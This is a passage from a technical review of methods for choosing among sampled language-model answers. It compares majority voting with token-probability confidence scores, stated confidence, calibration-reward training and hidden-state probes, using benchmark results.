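| Majority vote | 90.99 | 63.40 | 50.42 |
| Rank-weighted vote ($p=1.2$) | 90.95 | 64.10 | 50.85 |

Picking the most certain response clearly beat the baseline but did worse than the vote on every benchmark. It also gained less from extra samples. Going from 8 samples to 64 on MATH raised its accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for the vote. The other token-probability scores did even worse. On LiveBench-Math, a benchmark released after the model, only self-certainty kept improving at 32 and 64 samples, while the other scores levelled off or declined after 16.

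The rank-weighted vote in the last row, called Borda voting, combines the two kinds of signal. It ranks the N responses by self-certainty and gives the response at rank $r$

$$(N-r+1)^p$$

votes for its final answer. Setting $p=0$ gives the ordinary majority vote, and a very large $p$ amounts to picking the most certain response. Suppose $p=1$ and three of five samples share a wrong answer but have the lowest self-certainty. They get 3, 2 and 1 votes, a total of 6, while the two correct samples get 5 and 4 and win with 9. The method also limits the damage from one wrong response with an unusually high score. Such a response would have 5 votes, fewer than the 7 for two correct responses ranked just below it.

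Borda voting improves only slightly on a plain vote. Across four benchmarks and two sample sizes, accuracy averaged 56.15% for the vote and 56.51% for Borda voting with the best fixed exponent. Kang and colleagues compared exponents on the same questions they used to report accuracy, so part of the gain may come from that search. The wrong exponent can also lower accuracy. On MATH with 64 samples, $p=2$ gave 60.02%, more than three points below the vote. The methods ranked in the same order in a single trial of a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model on medium-difficulty MATH problems, where accuracy was 84.08% for the most certain response, 87.62% for the vote and 88.06% for the best Borda vote.

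How a selector combines the scores matters more than these gains suggest. Kang and colleagues also tried choosing the answer whose samples had the highest average self-certainty. On MATH, this scored 46.92% with 8 samples and 32.94% with 64, while taking the first extractable answer scored 49%. This is probably because a common answer's average settles near the middle of the range, while an answer that occurs only once can win with a single unusually high score. Drawing more samples produces more of these one-off answers, which would explain why accuracy fell.

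Self-certainty is more useful where voting is impossible. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems where sampled programs almost never match. On it, the program with the highest self-certainty was correct more often than the greedy one, for both Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and accuracy rose with more samples. Asking Llama to pick the most consistent program, as in universal self-consistency, did worse than greedy decoding. But greedy decoding is an easy baseline to beat. With the same Llama model, it scored below the first extractable answer on three of the four benchmarks with matchable answers. Self-certainty also left accuracy well below the ceiling and missed most of the available gain.

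### How well the scores rank answers to one question

Zhou and colleagues measured how well self-certainty and entropy rank responses from five open-weight reasoning models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. They computed both scores from the 20 most likely tokens at each position and averaged them over the full response. The table gives the within-question AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Self-certainty | Negative entropy |
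|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.672 | 0.499 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.644 | 0.502 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.655 | 0.666 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.573 | 0.482 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.510 |
| Average | 0.615 | 0.532 |

On average, self-certainty ranked a correct response above an incorrect one to the same question about 62% of the time. Entropy was close to chance for every model except the smaller Gemma. The log-probability of the top token averaged 0.528, while the gap in log-probability between the top token and the twentieth did as well as self-certainty, at 0.615. These results suggest that unlikely tokens carry some information that entropy barely reflects, so self-certainty's dependence on them may be less of a flaw than the four-token example made it seem.

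All of the scores were better at predicting which questions a model tends to get right than which of its responses to a given question are correct. For the gap between the first and twentieth tokens, the AUROC was 0.799 over all pairs of correct and incorrect responses, but only 0.583 over pairs that shared a question. (The 0.583 differs from 0.615 because it gives every pair equal weight.) The AUROC over all pairs is much higher because about 99% of those pairs came from different questions.

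### Dropping weak reasoning and stopping early

An average over a long response can hide a short stretch where the reasoning went wrong. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes DeepConf, a method for finding such stretches in a model's reasoning trace, the text it writes before answering. At each position, DeepConf measures confidence by averaging the negative log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens, a shortened form of self-certainty. It then averages confidence over a sliding group of, for example, 2,048 tokens. A trace's score can be the confidence of its lowest group, the average of its lowest tenth of groups, or the confidence of its last 2,048 tokens. The method keeps the highest-scoring 10% or 90% of traces and takes a vote weighted by confidence.

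To test this, they generated 4,096 traces per problem and repeatedly drew 512 of them. They tested models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on GPQA Diamond and four mathematics competitions. The table averages accuracy over 23 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain majority vote | 83.0% |
| All traces, weighted by average confidence | 83.0% |
| Top 10% by average confidence | 83.9% |
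| Top 10% by lowest group | 84.4% |
| Top 10% by last 2,048 tokens | 84.5% |
| Top 10% by first tenth of the trace | 81.9% |

Weighting alone changed almost nothing. Althoubi also found no weighted vote that reliably beat a plain one. One reason may be that raw scores differ too little. In the glasses example, the correct response's weight would exceed the wrong one's by only 4%, which rarely outweighs an extra vote. Dropping traces has a much larger effect because it removes 90% of the votes.

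Filtering samples by confidence can raise or lower accuracy, and the size of the change varies. Keeping the top 10% of traces by average confidence raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-8B, a distilled reasoning model, from 69.6% to 84.3% on the HMMT 2025 competition, but lowered that of GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 80.3% on the same problems. When each trace was scored by its least confident group of tokens, filtering helped in 12 of 20 settings and hurt in eight, for an average gain of 1.2 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to problems where the most confident traces share a wrong answer. Keeping the top 90% avoids most of the losses but also gives up most of the gains.

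Their best-known result is 99.9% on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 97.0% for the plain vote. That difference is about one of the exam's 30 problems. Repeating the draw 64 times makes the estimate precise for those 30 problems, but it doesn't show how often the method would help on new ones.

DeepConf can also run during generation. It completes 16 traces for a problem and sets a threshold from their lowest-group confidence. It abandons any new trace whose confidence falls below the threshold, and stops sampling once one answer has at least 95% of the weighted vote or it has drawn 512 traces. The results below use the stricter threshold, which aims to keep the top 10% of traces. BRUMO is another mathematics competition.

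| Model and benchmark | Vote of 512 | DeepConf | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 92.4% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76% |

Token probabilities account for only part of the savings. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, the full vote used 200 million tokens. Abandoning weak traces reduced this to 140 million, and stopping at agreement reduced it to 66 million. With the looser threshold, abandoning traces saved only about 3%, and almost all the rest of the savings came from stopping at agreement. A plain vote can also stop early, as in Ding's simulation, so a vote that always draws 512 samples uses more tokens than a baseline needs to.

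Zhou and colleagues also used confidence over the first 1,000 tokens of each trace to decide how many traces a question needed, and confidence over the last 500 to rank the traces for a weighted vote. This method scored 79.54%, compared with 78.71% for a plain vote over 256 traces, and used 82.4% fewer tokens. The ranking accounts for the gain in accuracy. With all 256 traces, it raised the vote's accuracy by one point on average, improving results for four of the five models and making no difference for GPT-OSS-20B, whose confidence was closest to chance. Using ranks spreads the weights from 1 to 256, so confidence influences the vote more than it would with raw scores.

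Ordinary sampling settings can matter more than any of these weights. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on GSM8K using eight responses from a model with half a billion parameters. A plain vote at temperature 1 scored 31.6%, a self-certainty method 32.2% and DeepConf 33.4%. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 raised the plain vote to 41.3%. A weak model probably gains more from a lower temperature than a strong one, but a confidence method still needs a well-tuned vote as its baseline.

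### Choosing from the first few words

If confidence could identify a good answer from its opening, a system would need to write only one answer in full. In *Maximizing Prefix-Confidence at Test-Time Efficiently Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Otth, Hübotter and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. They sampled several 32-token openings, kept the one with the highest total log-probability and let the model finish it. Because the openings are the same length, ranking them by total or by average log-probability gives the same order.

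| Method | Average accuracy on five benchmarks | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 47.3% | 10.7 |
| Best of 16 openings | 50.1% | 18.9 |
| Majority vote of 8 | 51.1% | 85.4 |

Choosing an opening achieved most of the vote's gain in less than a quarter of the time. The reason it worked is less clear. The four openings that Otth and colleagues print for an AIME problem mostly restate the question, so choosing by score may select a style of answer more than a line of reasoning.

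Studies of longer reasoning found that the opening holds little information about whether the answer is correct. Zhou and colleagues found that short prefixes ranked answers to the same question at close to chance, and that the signal grew stronger toward the end. Fu and colleagues found that filtering by the first tenth of the trace made the vote less accurate. However, *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation* (2026) reports that correct responses had higher self-certainty from the earliest steps. That analysis groups responses by whether they were correct, so easy problems could explain the gap by producing both more certainty and more correct answers. They can't explain the gain that Otth and colleagues measured, because accuracy improved on a fixed set of questions. But that gain comes from one small model with fairly short solutions, and it may not carry over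 to models that write thousands of tokens and revise their first ideas.

### Length, fluency and routine tokens

Otth and colleagues had much worse results when they scored complete answers. Picking the answer with the highest total log-probability gave 44.2% accuracy with eight answers and 42.2% with 16, both below the 47.3% for one answer. Self-certainty gave 45.2% and 43.3%. The single answer may have come from greedy decoding, which can be more accurate than a random sample, so these figures don't prove that choosing by confidence did worse than choosing at random. The decline from 8 to 16 answers is stronger evidence, because a random pick would not get worse with more samples. It suggests that the very highest scores went disproportionately to wrong answers.

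Otth and colleagues blame differences in length. Each additional token lowers the total log-probability or leaves it unchanged, so the total favours short answers. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect but can favour long answers instead, because repeated text is easy to predict and raises the average. Kang and colleagues found that longer responses scored higher on every measure they plotted except self-certainty. Average log-probability also gave high scores to responses with no answer, many of which were repetitive or rambling. Kang and colleagues removed these responses before selection, which may partly explain why self-certainty helped in their tests and hurt in those of Otth and colleagues.

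A high average may also reflect fluent sentences more than sound reasoning. Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in *Reasoning or Fluency?* by sampling ten responses per question from each of three small models, then scoring them in ways that made the links between reasoning steps harder to use. In one test, they scored each step with all earlier steps hidden. In others, they shuffled the steps or computed the scores with a half-billion-parameter model that was probably too small to follow the argument. They report that selection accuracy fell by less than 1% on average, and conclude that confidence mostly measures local fluency.

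The evidence is mixed because the paper's text and tables don't match. For Qwen3-8B on GPQA Diamond, the drop when the small model does the scoring is 3.86% in the text, but in the table accuracy falls from 52.0% to 32.8%. The larger drop would mean that the scores had depended on more than fluency. On MATH-500, the same model scored about 95% under every condition, but accuracy that high probably left few questions with both right and wrong samples. Kim and Kim also propose subtracting the disrupted score from the original one to isolate the part that reflects reasoning. According to the text, this gives a small gain, but in the table plain self-certainty does better on all five benchmarks.

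A simpler problem is that most tokens in a response involve no real decision. Zhou and colleagues found that punctuation, formatting, digits and mathematical symbols had higher average confidence than ordinary words, for every model and measure. When a word was split into several tokens, the later tokens also had higher confidence than the first, since they only complete the word's spelling. More formatting or longer words can therefore raise a response's average confidence. However, removing the later tokens from the average didn't reliably improve the ranking.

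Bahuguna measured how little one important token contributes to such an average. Responses by Qwen2.5-7B to GPQA Diamond questions were about 602 tokens long, only one of which was the chosen option letter. In a sample of 2,560 responses, entropy averaged 0.0536 at the answer token. It averaged 0.2232 over the whole response and 0.2237 without the answer token, so the overall average almost entirely measures the surrounding prose.

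This helps explain why entropy did no better than agreement when Bahuguna tried to decide how many samples to vote over. The entropy rule accepted the majority answer of four samples if their average entropy was low, and otherwise took the full vote. On the held-out questions, the rule's accuracy was within 0.001 of the full vote's for both Qwen and Llama, even though Bahuguna chose the entropy threshold on those same questions, which should have favoured the rule.

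### Confidence at the answer itself

One remedy is to measure confidence only where the model states its answer. Bahuguna drew 64 new responses from Qwen2.5-7B to each of the 198 questions and computed a margin, the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the most likely alternative. A margin of 10 means that the chosen letter was about 22,000 times as likely as that alternative.

Bahuguna found no detectable tendency for correct responses to have larger margins than incorrect responses to the same question. Over all questions, 82.0% of correct responses and 76.2% of incorrect ones had a margin above 10, a difference of 0.0586 (95% interval 0.0160 to 0.0994). But for the 186 questions that had both correct and incorrect responses, the average difference within a question was −0.0142 (interval −0.0501 to 0.0215). The overall association between margin and correctness had therefore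 come from differences between questions.

The likely reason is that the model gives its answer letter nearly all the probability in almost every response. On 69 questions set aside for this test, Bahuguna looked at responses that disagreed with the majority answer. Their median margin was at least 20.4, which means odds of hundreds of millions to one in favour of a letter that most of the other samples did not give. The reasoning seems to settle the choice before the model writes the letter. If so, the variation between samples comes from their reasoning, and the answer letter simply follows from it.

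These results come from one small model without reasoning training, on one multiple-choice benchmark. Bahuguna didn't build a selector from the margin, so a rule that uses only extreme values, or combines the margin with agreement, could still work. Zhou and colleagues got somewhat better results from the final-answer tokens of five reasoning models. For four of the models, these tokens ranked responses to the same question better than the reasoning or the closing summary did. The average AUROC for the final-answer tokens was 0.633, only slightly above the 0.615 for the whole response.

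## Does asking the model how sure it is help it choose?

Token probabilities measure confidence indirectly, from the text the model happened to write. A system can also ask the model directly whether its answer is right. The replies give a little information about which of several samples is better, enough to make a majority vote slightly more accurate but not enough to replace it. Training can make stated confidence much better calibrated, but there is little evidence so far that it makes the model better at choosing between answers to the same question.

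### Three ways to ask

Taubenfeld and colleagues let the model finish its reasoning and answer, then append a sentence that begins "Now I will rate my confidence in the proposed answer". The prompt ends with an opening bracket, and the model fills in what comes next. They compared three versions:

| Method | Scale in the prompt | What the system reads |
|---|---|---|
| Written score | 0 to 100 | The number the model writes |
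| Written yes or no | 0 or 1 | The digit the model writes |
| P(True) | 0 or 1 | The probability of the digit 1 |

The last two use the same prompt. The model answers it with a digit rather than "True" or "False" because some benchmark questions have those words as their answers, which seemed to confuse the model. Asking takes little extra compute, since the model has already processed the response and only has to read about 20 more tokens and generate one. Asking also leaves the responses unchanged, so a comparison with plain voting can use the same samples. But P(True) requires access to token probabilities, which not every service provides.

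A written reply loses information that the model's probabilities contain. Suppose the model gives the digit 1 a probability of 0.95 after one response and 0.60 after another. It will usually write 1 both times, so the written replies tie, while P(True) still favours the first response. A scale from 0 to 100 allows finer distinctions, but models use little of it, as with Landesberg's judge. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that over 98% of the scores Gemma 4 31B gave its answers on MMLU-Pro were exactly 100.

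Models probably report high confidence partly because of how they are trained. Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers, so a model gets no reward for reporting low confidence when it is unsure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. When they then asked the model for its confidence, nearly all its scores fell between 0.9 and 1. When scores are this similar, using them directly as weights hardly changes the result of a majority vote.

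### A vote weighted by confidence

Taubenfeld and colleagues turn the scores into voting weights with a softmax. With $m$ samples, the one with score $c_i$ gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m}e^{c_j/T}}$$

and the answer with the largest total weight wins. The temperature $T$ has nothing to do with the one used for sampling. It sets how much the scores count against the number of votes. A very high $T$ makes the weights equal, which gives the plain vote, and a $T$ near zero leaves the decision to the single highest score.

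For example, suppose three samples share a wrong answer with a P(True) of 0.90 each, and two correct samples have 0.95 each. At $T=1$, a correct sample weighs only 1.05 times as much as a wrong one, so the wrong answer wins. At $T=0.1$, it weighs 1.65 times as much, so the two correct samples outweigh the other three. The right temperature depends on the scale of the scores. With written scores from 0 to 100 and $T=1$, a lead of five points multiplies a sample's weight by 148, so the number of votes for each answer hardly matters. That setting made the vote less accurate than a plain vote, by 1.4% with 10 samples and 2.6% with 30.

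The main experiment used nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 2 to 123 billion parameters. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Taubenfeld and colleagues generated 30 responses per question and repeatedly drew sets of five or ten from those. They used a tenth of the questions to tune $T$ for each pairing of model and confidence score. They also tested response probability, which is the average token log-probability from the previous section converted back into a probability.

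A vote over ten samples weighted by P(True) was as accurate on average as a plain vote over 18.6 samples, so it needed 46% fewer. The table compares the four scores. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one), so lower is better. The accuracy gains are relative, so a gain of 1.1% would raise a vote's accuracy from 70% to 70.8%.

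| Score | Calibration error | Brier score | Within-question discrimination | Samples saved | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written yes or no | 0.005 | 0.187 | 52.2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Written 0–100 | 0.046 | 0.173 | 56.1% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Response probability | 0.090 | 0.192 | 59.0% | 31% | 0.8% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 0.182 | 62.3% | 46% | 1.1% |

The savings are much larger than the gains in accuracy because a plain vote improves slowly at this point, so it takes many extra samples to gain one percent. The comparison is also with a vote of fixed size, not one that stops early as in Ding's simulation.

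Much of the benefit comes from close votes. Using P(True) only to break ties raised accuracy by 1.3% with five samples and 0.7% with ten, compared with 1.6% and 1.1% for the full weighted vote. Returning the response with the highest P(True), regardless of the votes, was worse than plain voting by 1.9% with five samples and 4.5% with ten. As with self-certainty, a larger set of samples gives a wrong answer more chances to get the top score.

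Althoubi found no confidence-weighted vote that reliably beat a plain one. This may be compatible with the gain of about 1% that Taubenfeld and colleagues found, because they averaged over 36 pairs of model and benchmark, and a gain that small is hard to detect in a single pair. It can also easily disappear in practice, especially if the temperature doesn't suit the model.

### Good calibration and poor choices

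The written yes or no had the lowest calibration error but was the least useful score in the vote. The written 0–100 score had the best Brier score but saved fewer samples than P(True). Taubenfeld and colleagues conclude that the standard calibration measures are poor guides to selection. The ranking is only partly reversed, though. P(True) came second on both calibration measures, and response probability came last on both while saving about as many samples as the written 0–100 score.

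Within-question discrimination does put the four methods in the right order, as expected of a measure that compares samples for the same question. But with only four methods, a random order would be right one time in 24. The values are also close to the 50% expected by chance. P(True) ranked the correct sample above the incorrect one in about five out of eight pairs. The 52.2% for the written yes or no probably gives ties half credit, since a score with only two values must tie on many pairs.

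P(True) did better than chance for every model on every benchmark, with scores ranging from 53.5% for Qwen2.5-72B on BIG-Bench Hard to 81.4% for the 22-billion-parameter Mistral model on GSM8K. Scores didn't reliably improve with model size. In each of the three families, the middle-sized model had the highest average over the four benchmarks.

To see what P(True) responds to, two doctoral students looked for flawed reasoning in 90 responses to MMLU-Pro questions, without knowing the scores or the right answers. They found flaws in 67% of the responses that the model had scored low relative to its other samples, and in 33% of those it had scored high. Two flaws accounted for much of the difference. In 38% of the low-scored responses and 13% of the high-scored ones, the model had reached a result that wasn't among the options and then picked an option anyway. It had left calculations unfinished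 in 22% of the low-scored responses and 2% of the high-scored ones. P(True) therefore seems to detect visibly poor work, so it would help little against a wrong argument that reads well.

### Search agents

The models in that experiment date from 2024 and answered from memory. In *Beyond Confidence*, Kook, So and colleagues (2026) tested newer models as search agents, which look up documents over many steps before answering. They ran each of five models eight times on every question from four benchmarks. After each run, they asked the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100 and used it to weight that run's vote. They also tested DeepConf, which weights each run by the token probabilities in its least confident stretch. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five models.

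| Benchmark | Random pick | Majority vote | DeepConf vote | Stated-confidence vote | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 38.8% | 49.6% | 51.7% | 55.2% | 67.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 64.3% | 70.4% | 71.4% | 72.1% | 80.6% |
| GAIA | 73.4% | 80.6% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 91.4% |
| FRAMES | 84.6% | 87.2% | 87.7% | 86.4% | 95.1% |

Stated confidence beat the plain vote in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in two and lost in six, for an average gain of 1.8 points. Most of the gain came from BrowseComp, a set of hard questions about facts scattered across the open web, where it helped all five models. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On GAIA, stated confidence raised MiniMax-M2.7 from 87.4% to 91.3% but lowered Tongyi-DeepResearch from 79.6% to 73.8%. Nearly all the combinations had at most 150 questions, so many of the differences amount to one or two questions.

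BrowseComp is also the benchmark where the agents were least often right. Their wrong answers probably vary more there, so more votes are close enough for confidence scores to change the winner. This would fit the finding that much of P(True)'s benefit comes from breaking ties.

Kook and colleagues explain that token probabilities do less well in this setting because agents copy words from the documents they retrieve, and copied words are easy to predict whether or not the document answers the question. The typical Tongyi-DeepResearch run on BrowseComp-Plus took 93% of its content words from retrieved documents. On questions with more copying, the DeepConf scores of different runs were more alike, and the weighted vote moved closer to an unweighted one. Stated confidence avoids this problem, although the model still rates its answer after reading the same documents.

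A score from outside the model did better than either. Kook and colleagues weighted each run by the share of words in its final answer text that also appeared in the best-matching document. This beat the plain vote in all 20 combinations, by 3.3 points on average.

### Training models to state better confidence

If training that rewards only correctness inflates stated confidence, a different reward might fix it. Damani and colleagues have the model write an answer and then a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a penalty from the usual reward:

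$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-\big(q-\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\big)^2$$

If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct and the model states confidence $q$, the expected reward is $2pq-q^2$. This is largest when $q=p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. Both the correctness term and the penalty are necessary, because with the penalty alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

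On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.03 after RLCR and 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning. Its AUROC was 0.69 and 0.50, respectively, and its accuracy was about the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On six benchmarks from other domains, the calibration error was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with ordinary reinforcement learning. These tests used one answer per question, so they show better calibration across questions but not whether it helps choose between samples.

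Damani and colleagues then sampled repeatedly from the RLCR model. On average over seven datasets, a confidence-weighted vote beat both a plain vote and the single most confident answer. But all three selectors used the RLCR model, so the comparison doesn't show that the new reward made its confidence more useful for selection. The scores did depend on the response, since they varied more across 16 different responses to a question than across 16 ratings of one response. But some high scores were inconsistent on unfamiliar datasets, where the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 1.

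Wu and colleagues derived the same reward differently. They imagined users who want an answer only if its chance of being right exceeds some threshold. They first stated the threshold in the prompt, but changing it barely affected how often the model answered. They then averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Training Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with the averaged reward gave an AUROC of 0.902 on BeyondAIME, the set of 100 hard problems on which they also tested GPT-5, compared with 0.786 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The calibration error fell from 0.560 to 0.177.

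This study has the most direct evidence that training can improve selection. On BeyondAIME, selecting by the trained confidence beat both a majority vote and selecting by the confidence of a model trained only for correctness. The evidence is limited to 100 problems and one small model. The model with trained confidence was also more accurate than the correctness-only model (39.5% versus 36.1%), so better samples could explain part of its advantage over that model. Wu and colleagues warn that their training targets differences between questions, while selection depends on differences between answers to the same question.

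*Scaling with Confidence* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses trained confidence mainly to decide when to stop sampling. The model rates each of its answers from 1 to 10, and training rewards it for rating correct answers above 5 and incorrect ones at 5 or below. It also receives a reward for solving a question it failed every time before training, and a penalty for failing one it used to solve every time.

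Over three text benchmarks, this training gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B an average calibration error of 0.107, compared with 0.163 for RLCR and 0.300 for ordinary reinforcement learning. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, RLCR was better calibrated but less accurate. Agreement among ten samples from the models without this training separated right answers from wrong ones better than the new confidence scores did, with AUROCs of 0.744 and 0.721 compared with 0.696 and 0.691. The agreement scores require ten times as many samples, but a system that votes among its samples already has them.

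The stopping rule adds up the confidence behind each answer, with a rating of 10 counting as one full vote. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two largest totals, it computes

$$P=\frac{\int_0^{0.5}x^{c_2}(1-x)^{c_1}\,dx}{\int_0^{1}x^{c_2}(1-x)^{c_1}\,dx}$$

and stops when $P$ reaches a chosen threshold. When all the samples agree, this simplifies to $1-2^{-(c_1+1)}$. With a threshold of 0.95, four agreeing samples rated 10 are enough, while samples rated 5 would take seven. The system then returns the answer with the largest total.

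Yang and colleagues report that this method beat majority voting with as little as one-twelfth of the samples. That result combines the effects of early stopping and confidence ratings. If every rating were 10, the rule would simply count votes and would still stop early when the answers agreed. Confidence ratings let it stop sooner on answers the model rates highly, which saves samples if the ratings are right but makes the rule settle on a wrong answer if they are wrong. The training clearly improved calibration across questions, but the savings alone don't show that it improved the choice among samples.

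### Confidence or commitment?

A model's stated confidence may measure something other than its chance of being correct. Kumaran tested this in two phases, using a design borrowed from experiments on animal decisions. In the first phase, a model answered a question and separately rated its confidence, without being told about the second phase. In the second, it was shown its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran then compared how well the confidence rating predicted that decision with how well it predicted whether the answer was correct.

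Kumaran tested four models without extended reasoning on MMLU-Pro and on factual questions from SimpleQA converted to multiple choice, and four reasoning models on those two benchmarks and two harder ones. Stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across combinations of model, benchmark and prompt. The probability of the answer token was not clearly better at predicting one than the other.

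A gap like this could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model stands by its answer whenever its confidence passes some level, its confidence will predict its decisions better than it predicts correctness. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that answer-token probability could account for, using the models without extended reasoning. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness, at 0.49. The argument relies on token probability capturing most of the evidence about correctness. That is plausible for these models, because token probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, but less plausible for the reasoning models, where stated confidence was the better predictor in four of seven comparisons.

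The models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, so whether a model withholds an answer carries some information about whether it is correct. But if a model gives a wrong answer most often and with high confidence, weighting votes by confidence won't correct the error. Kumaran used one answer per question, so we can't tell from the study how often this happens among samples.

For the same reason, Kumaran's results don't show that answer-token probability is the better selector. Bahuguna found that a similar measure predicted correctness across questions but could not rank samples for a single question.

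Kumaran also looked for the source of the difference inside Gemma 4. Probes read the hidden state immediately after the answer, before the model saw the second prompt. They predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer with an AUROC of 0.94, but whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Pushing the model's activations along a direction associated with low stated confidence made it withhold more answers, even after Kumaran removed the part of that direction shared with token probability.

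## Can a model's activations pick answers that its outputs miss?

A probe scores an answer from the model's hidden states, so the score doesn't depend on what the model writes when asked about that answer. Probes can sometimes find a correct answer that the model rarely gives. But their gains over a majority vote are usually small, and in several careful tests there were none.

### From hidden states to a choice

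To build a selector of this kind, a developer starts with questions that have known answers, samples several responses to each, and labels every response right or wrong. The developer then records each response's hidden state at a chosen layer and token. The simplest probe is a logistic regression, which turns the hidden state $h$ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s=\sigma(w^\top h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

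Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that correct responses get high scores and incorrect ones get low scores. The developer repeats this for several layers and keeps the layer that works best on separate validation questions. For a new question, the system samples N responses, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring one.

The activations come from the answering model, but the probe is trained on labeled examples, and the labels determine which pattern in the activations it learns to detect.

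The choice of layer often makes little difference. Xi and colleagues tried every layer and seven token positions, and settled on the last token before the answer, at layer 24 of 40 in Qwen3-14B. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, choosing answers by probe score gave an accuracy between 74.8% and 77.8% at every layer. Replacing the logistic regression with a small neural network didn't consistently improve the scores.

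The choice of training examples may matter more. Let $u_q$ be the average hidden state over all responses to question $q$, and let $v_i$ be the amount by which response $i$ differs from it. Before the sigmoid, the scores of two responses to the same question differ by

$$w^\top(u_q+v_i)-w^\top(u_q+v_j)=w^\top(v_i-v_j).$$

The shared part, $u_q$, cancels, so only the differences between responses can affect the choice. But a probe trained on responses to many questions can greatly reduce its error by using $u_q$ alone, which may indicate how hard the question is. Such a probe, like the one Bulut rebuilt, would have a high AUROC over all responses but be useless for choosing among responses to the same question.

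### A reward for every token

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, use the whole response instead of a single token. Their method, SWIFT, joins the hidden states of all layers at token $t$ into one long vector $h_t$. A linear function of this vector gives two numbers, a reward $r_t$ and a gate $\tilde g_t$ that sets how much the token counts:

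$$\begin{pmatrix}\tilde g_t\\ r_t\end{pmatrix}=Wh_t+b,\qquad g_t=\sigma(\tilde g_t),\qquad R=\frac{\sum_t g_t r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

For example, if three tokens have rewards of 2, −1 and −1, their plain average is 0, but gates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 raise the score to 1.45. The gate lets SWIFT ignore the routine tokens that dominate an average of token probabilities. In the examples Guo and colleagues show, numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "answer" had some of the most extreme weighted rewards.

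SWIFT was trained separately for each model and dataset, on eight labeled responses to each of 6,000 questions. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems. Skywork is a reward model with about 7.5 billion parameters, while SWIFT has at most 300,000.

| Answering model | One sample | SWIFT, 4 samples | SWIFT, 64 samples | Skywork, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 49.8% | 53.6% | 48.8% |
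| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2% | 55.4% | 62.6% | 53.4% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.0% | 57.8% | 62.8% | 61.6% |

SWIFT also did well outside mathematics, raising Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on a set of code-comprehension questions from 47.6% with one sample to 85.0% with 64. The best of the reward models reached 76.0%. When SWIFT used only four of the 33 layers, its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 74.6% to 74.5%.

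However, the SWIFT paper mainly compares its method with reward models, and a majority vote is a harder baseline on this kind of problem. Kang and colleagues took a plain majority vote over 64 samples from the same Llama-3.1-8B model and scored 63.4% on MATH and 91.0% on GSM8K, compared with SWIFT's 62.6% and 90.6%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different temperatures and test questions, but it suggests that SWIFT may do no better than a majority vote.

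### Distance from past successes

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, use a method with no trained weights at all. For each response, they subtract the hidden states at the start of the reasoning from those at the end, at every layer:

$$\Delta h=h_{\text{end}}-h_{\text{start}}$$

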